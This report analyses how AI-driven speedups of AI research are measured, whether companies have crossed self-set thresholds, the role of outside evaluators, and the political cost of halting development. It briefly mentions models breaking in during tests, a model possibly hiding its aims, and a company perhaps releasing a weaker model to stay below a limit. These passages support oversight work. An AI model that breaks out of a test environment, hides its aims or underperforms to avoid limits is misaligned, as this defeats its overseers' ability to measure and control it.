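The most direct approach is to measure how fast the models improve, regardless of how the research is done. The Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by about 15 points a year. If progress became twice as fast, the index would rise by an extra 15 points a year, or a little under 4 extra points a quarter.

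A single model can add more than that. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, added about 6 points. The table shows how long a lasting speedup would take to add as much.

| Research speedup | Extra points per quarter | Time to add an extra 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 1.9 | 10 months |
| 2x | 3.8 | 5 months |
| 3x | 7.5 | 2.4 months |
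| 5x | 15 | 1.2 months |

A fivefold speedup would stand out almost at once, but for about five months a twofold speedup could be mistaken for one good model. Telling them apart would require waiting for several more models, and a rule that required a sustained speedup would add the drawback described earlier.

This happened with Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its best models had been improving by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend, or five extra months of progress. *Over eight months of progress in two* converted the jump into a time horizon of 87 hours, while METR could say only that it was at least 16 hours. But Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model, scored on the old trend, which suggested that the jump might be a single event. If the pace had then returned to normal, a year that included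 the jump would still have looked about 1.4 times as fast as usual.

According to Zvi, Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 says that a change of slope now fits its scores better than the one-time jump Anthropic had described before. Reaching this conclusion took about seven months and several new models.

METR's central estimate of 1.9x also comes from Anthropic's index. Its 95 per cent range, 1.5x to 2.8x, covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4x when models from other companies are included.

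Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so comparing it with them would understate its progress. Zvi suggests a version of the first explanation. Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on the index and has now matched it, so some of its acceleration may have come from catching up as it gained resources, and that part would not continue now that it has caught up.

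METR acknowledges other weaknesses in the index. Its tasks have easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate how much models improve at real work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast by comparison.

A company can move the index in either direction. Companies normally want a high score, and they could raise it by training a model to do well on the tests. A company trying to stay below a limit could leave its strongest models out of the calculation, or release a version that was worse at AI research. Zvi considers it plausible that Anthropic did the latter with Mythos 5.2, because the early version METR tested was better at AI research than the released model. There could be ordinary reasons for the difference, and he has no direct evidence of intent. Either way, a rule would have to cover models that companies use only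 internally.

### The efficiency of training

Forethought's warning sign relies on software progress. The best-known estimate, from Epoch AI, is that the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

If software progress doubled in speed, the requirement would halve every four months, which is only just outside the range for the old pace. A company would also have to estimate the new pace, with its own error. If both estimates were as uncertain as Epoch's and their errors were independent, a measured doubling would be compatible with anything from no acceleration to a 4.5x speedup.

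A company could do better than Epoch, which had to rely on published results from many developers. It could train small models on the same data, some with last year's methods and some with this year's, and compare how much computing power each needed. Forethought's rule that companies should measure progress every two months probably assumes something like this. But these experiments would miss much of the recent progress, which comes from reasoning training. Researchers at Epoch have described the evidence on efficiency as "pretty shoddy". The company would also choose which methods and tests to compare, so it could include or leave out an important discovery.

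### What caused the acceleration

Even an exact measurement of the pace of research would not show whether AI caused a speedup. Companies keep buying more chips and hiring more people, and either can speed up progress without help from AI.

Redwood Research attributes about a third of AI progress to bigger training runs. If a company doubled the growth rate of its training runs while its research went no faster, overall progress would be about 1.3 times as fast (2/3 + 1/3 × 2). By the same formula, a company with three times as many chips for experiments as its previous growth rate would have given it could expect an overall speedup of about 1.4x, even if AI had made none of its staff faster. If either speedup triggered a halt, the cause would be increased spending rather than AI's effect on research.

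METR guesses, partly by ruling out other causes, that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration at Anthropic. It has ruled out faster growth in training computing power. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast about METR's report, that a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speedup but could not explain why it has lasted. METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. It could not publish most of its evidence for the 80 per cent, so outsiders have to trust its judgement.

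Applying a rule that counts only acceleration caused by AI requires knowing AI's share of the speedup. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra speed, the overall pace of progress has to reach 2.25x before AI alone has doubled it. If AI accounts for half, the pace has to reach 3x. Two people who agreed about the pace could therefore disagree by months about when such a rule had taken effect.

Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI agents. These reports would make it easier to attribute a speedup to AI, because someone could check whether progress had sped up by more than the extra spending would explain. They would still not show what a company without AI would have achieved.

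But a rule for halting may not need to identify what caused the speedup. Safety staff have less time to study each model when progress is fast, whether AI or chips caused it, so a rule about the total pace would address that danger. The cause matters more for predicting what happens next, because only a speedup caused by AI can lead to further speedup on its own.

### How Anthropic judged its own line

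Anthropic has had to compare numbers like these with its own threshold, a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In July, it reported that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed that threshold, and its August risk report concluded the same about its other models. In September, Anthropic again found no sustained 2x acceleration, although its report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5x or more, according to Zvi. The estimate in the next model report was 1.7x, and in early November METR published an estimate of 1.9x.

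A few days later, Anthropic put the figure for Mythos 5.2 at 1.88x, with a range of 1.62x to 2.28x. Of the 100 times it fitted the trend to its data, 32 gave 2x or more. Anthropic reported that the model had not crossed the 2x line. Zvi objects that nobody could claim this with confidence when about a third of the company's own calculations put the model at or over the line.

The day after the release, Anthropic updated its share prospectus to say that it had met the threshold after all. Its policy applies when the company observes or expects the stated acceleration, and Anthropic now expected future models to cause it. Zvi and Cotra at METR think current models had already met the threshold.

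The uncertainty in this case was fairly small, and whether a rule would have stopped development depended mainly on the burden of proof. If Anthropic's range always had the same width relative to its estimate, the company could be confident that the speedup was below 2x only while its estimate was under about 1.65x, and confident that it was above 2x only once the estimate passed about 2.3x. A rule that stopped development unless the company could show it was below 2x would probably have taken effect with the 1.7x estimate, before METR published, while a rule that required proof of exceeding 2x still would not have taken effect.

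The main obstacle is that Anthropic's policy did not say which rule applied, and Anthropic itself judged the result. Vague measurement is a smaller problem, because either rule could have been written in advance and Anthropic's figures would have given a clear answer under both.

### Outside evaluators

Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators employee-like access is partly a response to this conflict of interest. METR's study at Anthropic began earlier and separately, but it is the best available test of the idea. METR spent eleven weeks on the study with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen employees and saw scores for unreleased models. It took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

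The study took roughly half a year of one person's work. It produced a higher estimate than Anthropic had published, included models the public did not know about, and cast doubt on Anthropic's August conclusion. Even without access, METR had found serious problems in the company's February risk report, including an argument that did not account for how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. This record is good evidence that outsiders can correct a company's reading of its own data.

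Evaluators do much less to reduce uncertainty. METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Eleven weeks is also a long time for a trigger, because at twice the usual pace, about five months of ordinary progress would happen in that time.

Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and share its main conclusions. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but he said that publishing what drives the speedup would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, ETV Bharat reports. This is a good reason to keep the details from competitors, but not from a government agency that could read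 them in confidence and would need to do so before ordering a halt.

Access depends on the company's goodwill in other ways. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR says OpenAI did not use its review to change any conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Zvi reports that the promised evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are not getting the full access that employees have, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. A law could fix the terms of access so that a company could not narrow them as it approached a line.

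### Combining measures and setting the line low

Several weak measures together can be more reliable than any one of them. Suppose three measures err independently, and each has a 20 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling of research speed. If a halt requires at least two of the three to indicate a doubling, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 10 per cent and the chance of detection rises to about 90 per cent.

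That calculation assumes that the measures go wrong independently. Time horizons, capability indices and companies' research tests all rely on tasks with clear answers, so if models were much better at such tasks than at real research, all three would be wrong together. A good combination would mix different kinds of evidence, such as an index of capability, the efficiency of training, a randomised comparison between models and an independent rating of AI-led research. Chan and colleagues propose that governments require standard reports covering much of this list and fund outside groups to do the measuring. Comparable reports would also show whether one company or the whole industry was speeding up.

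The other remedy is to set the halt threshold well below the danger level, to allow for measurement error. The top of METR's range for Anthropic is about 1.5 times its central estimate. OpenAI's Critical level describes research going five times as fast. If METR's error is typical, a halt meant to begin before the true speedup reaches that level should start when the estimate reaches about 3.4x. For Forethought's danger threshold, which corresponds to an overall speedup of about 2.3x, the halt should start at about 1.6x. Forethought's measured warning sign corresponds to about 1.7x, so it leaves nearly enough room for error.

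The same reasoning works badly for low thresholds. To stop before a true 2x speedup, people would have to act at an estimate of about 1.4x. That is barely above the 1.15x to 1.3x that Greenblatt had expected for an ordinary 2026, so false alarms would be common. A low threshold is practical only if crossing it leads to something less disruptive than a halt, such as closer monitoring or an outside study like METR's.

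Current measurements are therefore good enough to trigger an investigation at a speedup of around 1.5x, and probably a halt at 3x or more. At 2x, where several published thresholds are set, a halt would depend more on which side had the burden of proof than on the measurement.

### Which lines have been crossed

The table gives the status of each published or proposed line as of November 2026. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have said they crossed one. On 17 November, OpenAI released the model that did so, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

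| Line | Crossed? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Yes | OpenAI's own rating of GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not according to OpenAI | OpenAI rates its newest model at High. In June, METR agreed that GPT-5.6 Sol was below Critical |
| Anthropic, sustained 2x | Yes, on expected progress. People dispute whether current models have crossed it | Anthropic's estimate of 1.88x and METR's of 1.9x |
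| Google DeepMind, pace of progress or replacing a research team | Unknown | The line on pace has no number, and METR studied only Anthropic |
| Forethought, warning sign at 2x software progress | Possibly, at Anthropic | METR measured all progress, against a later starting period |
| Forethought, danger threshold at 3x software progress | Probably not | It corresponds to about 2.3x overall, which is above METR's estimate but inside its range |
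| Scientists' rule of 2024, no self-improvement without human approval | Depends on the meaning of "improve" | AI writes most of Anthropic's new code, and people still approve the work |
| Two-month time horizon | Not on METR's standard scoring in June | METR cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and Anthropic reports success on month-long research tasks |
| OpenAI's perplexity limit | No line to cross yet | OpenAI has not set a value |

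## The political cost of stopping before visible harm

In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each said it had crossed one of its own thresholds for AI research automation, and both continued developing AI, as their rules allowed. Under a rule that required a halt, companies, investors and customers would immediately lose money or useful products in return for protection against harm that might never have happened. Critics of a pre-emptive halt think that few people will accept this trade, and that those who promise to accept it will change their minds when the time comes.

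### Why a successful halt can look like a mistake

Suppose a government halts AI development for a year because it sees a one in ten chance of catastrophe, and the year passes quietly. If the danger was real, the halt prevented it. If the danger was never real, nothing would have happened anyway. Observers see the same quiet year in both cases, so it gives them no reason to change their minds. If they put the probability of danger at *p* before the halt, Bayes' rule gives the same figure afterwards:

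*p* × 1 / (*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 1) = *p*

A government that waits can learn more than one that halts. If a danger has a 10 per cent chance of being real, and a real danger would show itself within the year four times out of five, then a year with no halt and no sign of danger lowers that chance to about 2 per cent. People who wanted to wait can therefore be shown to have been right, which is usually impossible for people who wanted to halt.

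Officials sometimes get credit for preventing harm. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she found the safety evidence inadequate. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in countries that had allowed it, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. Americans could see what she had prevented because other countries were less careful. A worldwide AI halt would leave no such comparison, and if only one country halted, a catastrophe elsewhere might reach it too. But researchers could find evidence of danger during the halt, for example that a model had been hiding its aims. A halt that lets people study existing models is therefore easier to defend afterwards than one that stops all work.

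Companies also bear the cost of halting differently from the rest of the world. According to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.63 trillion on 3 December 2026. Suppose five companies, each worth $1.6 trillion and equally likely to cause a catastrophe, together create a 2 per cent chance of one. The catastrophe would do $20 trillion of damage, including the loss of all five companies, and halting would cost each company $10 billion. All of these figures except the company value are invented.

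| Who halts | Benefit to the world | Benefit to each halting company | Cost to each halting company |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | $80 billion | $6.4 billion | $10 billion |
| All five | $400 billion | $32 billion | $10 billion |

When one company halts alone, the risk falls from 2 to 1.6 per cent. The world's expected losses fall by eight times what the halt costs, but the company loses money because it can't lose more than it is worth in a disaster and its rivals still create most of the risk. If all five companies halt, each one's expected losses fall by three times what it pays. So even a company that believes in the danger may refuse to stop alone and sincerely ask for a law that stops everyone.

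Nick Reese, a former technology policy official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggests judging AI as people judge airlines, which succeed when they run on time and go for years without a crash. He points out in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that people tolerate serious AI failures but not airline crashes. Airlines show that people can learn to value the absence of harm. But passengers know what a crash is like, and regulators can calculate the crash rate. Nobody has a similar record for the loss of control of an advanced AI system.

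### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic is the best test of whether a company will accept losses to stop early, because it promised to do so and then withdrew the promise. Its first responsible scaling policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing when its protections fell behind its models' abilities. The models were then far from the higher thresholds, so the promise required little sacrifice. In February 2026, with the thresholds much closer, Anthropic removed it. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

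The new condition makes sense for a company that fears a less careful rival will take its place. But it would make Anthropic least likely to stop when the race was closest, which is when companies have the most reason to cut corners.

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei described a similar problem among AI safety campaigners, including Anthropic. They had mostly asked for measures that kept options open or gave the world more information, such as transparency laws, because that was all that felt possible. He thought these measures were not enough, and said that evidence of AI's power and risks had become undeniable in the preceding months. His main example was the discovery that Mythos Preview and other frontier models posed real risks to cybersecurity. By his account, seeing a dangerous ability demonstrated changed what he thought campaigners could ask for.

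InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that by November, Amodei was welcoming the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises, while arguing that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. This is a good argument for a law, and Anthropic's own reversal nine months earlier is some of the clearest evidence for it.

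### The six-week delay

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted at least six more weeks to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. He also said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

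The postponement was one of several measures, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei calls experiments rather than permanent commitments.

| Activity | What Anthropic decided |
|---|---|
| Pretraining the next frontier model | Starts in January at the earliest |
| General release of new frontier models | Paused until the company is better at detecting misuse |
| Using a newly trained frontier model for capabilities research | Barred for the first 14 days |
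| Alignment, security and safeguards | Continue, with dozens of staff moved from capability teams and over 100 more moving |
| Selling existing models | Continues |
| Using unreleased models for other research | Continues |

The staff now moving include several of the company's most senior capability leads, so their move probably slows capability work more than the 14-day wait does. But Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 only that month, so it had a new product to sell during the delay. Business Standard reported that, on the day of the announcement, Anthropic also disclosed that unreleased Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm related to a kind of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Nothing on the list stops the company from searching for better training methods, which it could use in January.

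Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead of a competitor, the delay would use up half its lead. Google did not slow down alongside Anthropic. Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to Amodei's plan, counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November, and Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Google executive Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

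Anthropic's delay is evidence against the claim that nobody will give up anything to stop before harm. But it is weak evidence that a company would accept a long halt at a research milestone, because Anthropic chose the length of the delay and could end it whenever it was satisfied. It also acted after a summer of incidents across the industry, including three break-ins by its own models during tests. People at the company had already seen enough to worry them, even if no single event prompted the delay.

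### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has attacked Anthropic from the opposite side to the campaigners. In September, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). To discipline AI, he wanted to rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause, instead of a system of government approval.

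When Amodei called for legislation in November, Sacks accused Anthropic of *regulatory capture*, or shaping rules to suit the companies they are supposed to control. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* quotes him as saying it "could not be more obvious". He pointed to the low computing threshold in the bill Anthropic's lobbyists had circulated, arguing that a start-up that adapted a freely available model above the threshold would presumably have to follow every rule written for the largest companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his worry that the extra costs would give better-funded companies an edge.

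This is a fair criticism of the draft, and legislators could answer it by raising the threshold and exempting companies that only adapt an existing model. It applies less to Amodei's essay, which proposes rules only for companies at or near the frontier.

OhmyNews is also suspicious of the timing of Amodei's essay, which he published after Google's Gemini 4 had begun to beat Claude in coding and other areas. A company that is falling behind benefits when everyone slows down. But if that was the motive, Anthropic's decision to postpone its own model was odd, because the delay widened the gap and no law was about to hold Google back. Amodei may believe in the danger and also know that a common limit would suit Anthropic.

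Liability would not remove the problem Sacks wants it to solve. It gives companies a reason to be careful before harm occurs, but only up to the amount they could be made to pay. A company worth $1.6 trillion has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $2 trillion or $20 trillion. Liability works better for the smaller harms that have happened so far, and Amodei's plan keeps it.

According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but does not discuss how to keep the officials who could block it trustworthy. Officials could use that power to protect favoured companies. A halt would need rules on appeals and published reasons, which take time to write and debate.

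### Critics who thought it was too little

Others saw the same announcement as an excuse to continue. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that approving models one at a time will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams. Like Sacks, they worry about regulatory capture, but he expects rules too heavy for small companies to follow, while they expect rules that barely affect large ones.

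Charlie Bullock of LawAI liked the essay but predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong laws, citing mainly its October draft bill. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the bill as a translation of the company's published ideas, shared with a few congressional offices. He said it left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so starting with a weak one was a bad sign.

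Bullock suggests settling much of this dispute by having someone write the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it. The answer would reveal more about the company's intentions than another essay, because supporting a specific bill would use up political influence and could lead to limits that Anthropic could not later remove by itself.

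### The share price

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay. The company had been listed for only eleven days, so investors' reaction looked like a rare measure of the cost of stopping early.

| Date in 2026 | Price | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $83 offer price, $97.17 at the close | First day of trading |
| 25 November | $73.85 at its lowest | The slump reaches its low |
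| 27 November | $91.88 at the close | Last trading day before the essay |
| 30 November | $106.45 at the close | Amodei publishes the essay |
| 3 December | $122.18 during trading | Record high |

That one day is weak evidence. The price had already risen 24 per cent from its lowest point before Amodei published his essay, and it kept rising for days afterwards. CNA's *Anthropic shakes off post-IPO slump to surpass debut opening price* attributes the slump largely to investors' unease about slow returns on AI spending and a leadership crisis at the chip company Nvidia. Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, had also each sold more than $280 million of shares. The price could have rebounded from such a slump without the essay. Shares in several cybersecurity companies also rose by 8 to 12 per cent on the same Monday.

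Nitzberg's (2026) headline, *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*, paired the stock's rise with the CEO's push for regulation. The German investors' article *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) said that nobody could show the essay had caused the rise.

Even if it had, the cause could be that investors thought a six-week delay would cost little, or that they expected regulation to protect Anthropic from competitors, as Sacks suspects. The price gives some reason to doubt that investors will always punish a company for a short delay. It is almost no evidence of how they would react to a halt with no end date, which would threaten the future sales that make the company worth over a trillion dollars.

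### What the incidents of 2026 led to

The summer's incidents suggest that visible harm does not make limits politically easy. OpenAI paused parts of its training, but later said the September pause had hurt its competitive position. It also asked for common standards so that companies that take more time over safety don't fall behind. The incidents had persuaded OpenAI to pause, but competition still gave it a reason to resume as soon as possible.

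The government's main response was the White House accord of 29 September, which President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The signatories cannot sue each other over it. InfoCom reports that Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress and has cited the risk of China catching up to argue for milder ones.

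Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the same month. Sanders said that when people are racing towards a cliff, "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal." On 30 November, Casar was still asking for support, and answered Amodei with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." If the bill has not passed when a new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to introduce it again. Democrats did well in the November elections, so the bill may then get more votes, but Trump could veto it.

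| Response | Would it bind companies? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September | No | Companies have signed it, and carrying it out is voluntary |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | Yes, with a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI | Not law |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Yes, but it would let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent | A draft shared with congressional offices |
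| Amodei's five principles, November | Yes, including power to block training | No bill text and no sponsor in Congress |

The incidents led to voluntary promises and a tougher debate, but not to a binding federal limit on AI development. California and New York require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the European Union has stricter duties for the most capable models. Legislators passed all three laws before the summer of 2026, and Business Standard notes that none limits how quickly models can improve themselves.

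The firmest federal action of the year came earlier and was a response to what this report calls demonstrated capability, not to harm. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier models. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials decided that it had abilities like those that led to the restrictions on Anthropic.

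The episode suggests that governments sometimes act before something goes wrong. An administration that disliked regulation imposed heavy costs on two of the country's most valuable companies within weeks, because it thought the models could be dangerous and it already had the legal power. But it restricted only the release of finished models, not training. Fortune also described the process as having few rules and little transparency. Companies could not have planned for it as they could for a published threshold.

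The incidents may have been too small to show what visible harm would lead to. Nobody was hurt, and people outside the industry could easily ignore a break-in at a company that hosts AI models. A disaster that killed people would create much stronger pressure. But if mild harm does not lead to binding limits, the political argument for waiting depends on severe harm.

### Two pauses in biology

Biologists have paused research both before and after visible trouble.

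In the early 1970s, researchers learned to join DNA from one organism to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria carrying new genes might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria antibiotic resistance they did not naturally have, or inserting genes from cancer-causing viruses. Nobody had been harmed, but as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

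The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, around 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety measures that matched each experiment's estimated risk. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the work proved safer than people had feared.

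Because nothing went wrong, the moratorium has two reputations. Many people remember it as a model of responsible science, but James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake. Later evidence suggests that the dangers were small, which supports his view in hindsight. But the scientists didn't have that evidence in 1974, and the moratorium delayed some of their experiments by only seven months while they worked out how to proceed.

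The other pause concerned *gain-of-function* research, here meaning experiments that could make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. Scientists had argued about such work since 2011, when two teams made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories had a series of accidents, though nobody fell ill. Dozens of staff may have been exposed to live anthrax, a flu sample turned out to contain a dangerous strain of bird flu, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom.

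In October 2014, the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked researchers who already had funds to pause voluntarily. Officials later exempted about half of the roughly twenty projects affected. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government replaced it with a system for reviewing proposed experiments before funding them. The dispute continued, and in May 2025 Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function work.

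None of the 2014 laboratory accidents came from gain-of-function experiments, but they made laboratory safety a public issue, and critics of gain-of-function research already had a proposal that officials could use. This suggests that an incident can lead to limits on something more dangerous than the incident itself if someone has already prepared the limits. The precedent is mildly encouraging for people who want AI hacking incidents to lead to rules on automated AI research.

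Both cases differ from AI in ways that make a halt harder:

- **Money.** The US government paid for much of the research in both cases, and could stop it by withholding grants. Anthropic raised $93.5 billion on the stock market in November 2026, so no single funder can stop its work.
- **What stopped.** Biologists put off particular experiments and continued with the rest of their research. A halt to frontier AI development would close off the main business of several companies.
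- **Knowing when to resume.** At Asilomar, scientists could match better containment to greater risk. AI developers have no agreed way to show that a model with hidden aims is safe.
- **Who decides.** The scientists who signed the 1974 letter ran laboratories of their own and could stop their own experiments. The AI employees who signed the open letter in July 2026 mostly cannot.

However, frontier AI development needs huge numbers of chips in a few places, so a halt might be easier to enforce than limits on recombinant DNA, which many ordinary laboratories could use.

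### What the public says it wants

Majorities of Americans favoured caution before the incidents of 2026. In a Gallup poll in spring 2025, 80 per cent of respondents preferred to keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred to develop it as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. In a Harris poll for Axios the same year, 77 per cent said companies should develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs.

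These results suggest that politicians would not have to persuade voters that AI needs limits. But the questions mentioned only mild, general drawbacks. Neither poll asked about stopping altogether, or whether people would accept a halt that lowered the value of their pensions, took away a product they were expecting, or left Chinese companies free to continue. The Gallup question also combined AI safety with data security, which many people care about for other reasons.

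The polls also don't measure how much people care. A voter may prefer slower development and still choose a candidate because of prices or healthcare, while a company that would lose billions has a strong reason to lobby on this one question. The policy can therefore remain politically difficult even when most people agree with it.

### Ways to lower the cost

Supporters of a pre-emptive halt have three main replies, which work best together.

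The first is to commit now to a line that companies have not yet reached, which sceptics can accept without giving up much, as with an if-then commitment. Anthropic's dropped pledge shows the weakness of leaving this to companies, since it lasted only until keeping it looked burdensome. A law would be harder to abandon because a company could not change it alone. If the law also stated the required response in advance, officials would not have to argue for a halt from scratch once the line was crossed. Amodei's proposed thresholds, which could block training when safety measures had not kept up, would go some way towards this.

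A common rule would also change the calculation. In the five-company example, a company that halts alone loses money, but if all five halt, each gets back three times its cost. This is why Amodei and OpenAI ask for limits on everyone, and they can be sincere in asking even if they would not stop alone. Rules that applied only in America would leave out China. In his September essay, Amodei listed possible agreements with China in order of difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

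He compared the last of these to treaties that limited nuclear missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He thought that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress would give up little strategic advantage. That may be right, but he also wants to stop shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off its remote access to data centres, which would give China less reason to cooperate. A full halt would be harder to agree on than a speed limit, since each side would worry more about the other cheating.

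The remaining reply is to build the means to stop before trying to stop. The employees' open letter takes this position. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* stresses that the letter asks for preparation and does not ask anyone to slow down now. That makes it much easier for companies to support. The export controls used in the summer of 2026 suggest that preparation matters, because officials acted quickly with powers they already had. The gain-of-function pause also suggests this, because critics had been making their case for three years before it.

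But companies can also support preparation as a way of avoiding a decision. Amodei wrote in June that measures to preserve options had not been enough. Inspectors, chip monitoring and agreed measurements would make a halt faster and cheaper, but a government would still have to order it. As of early December 2026, the president, who would have to give that order, was warning that strict rules would make America lose its lead.
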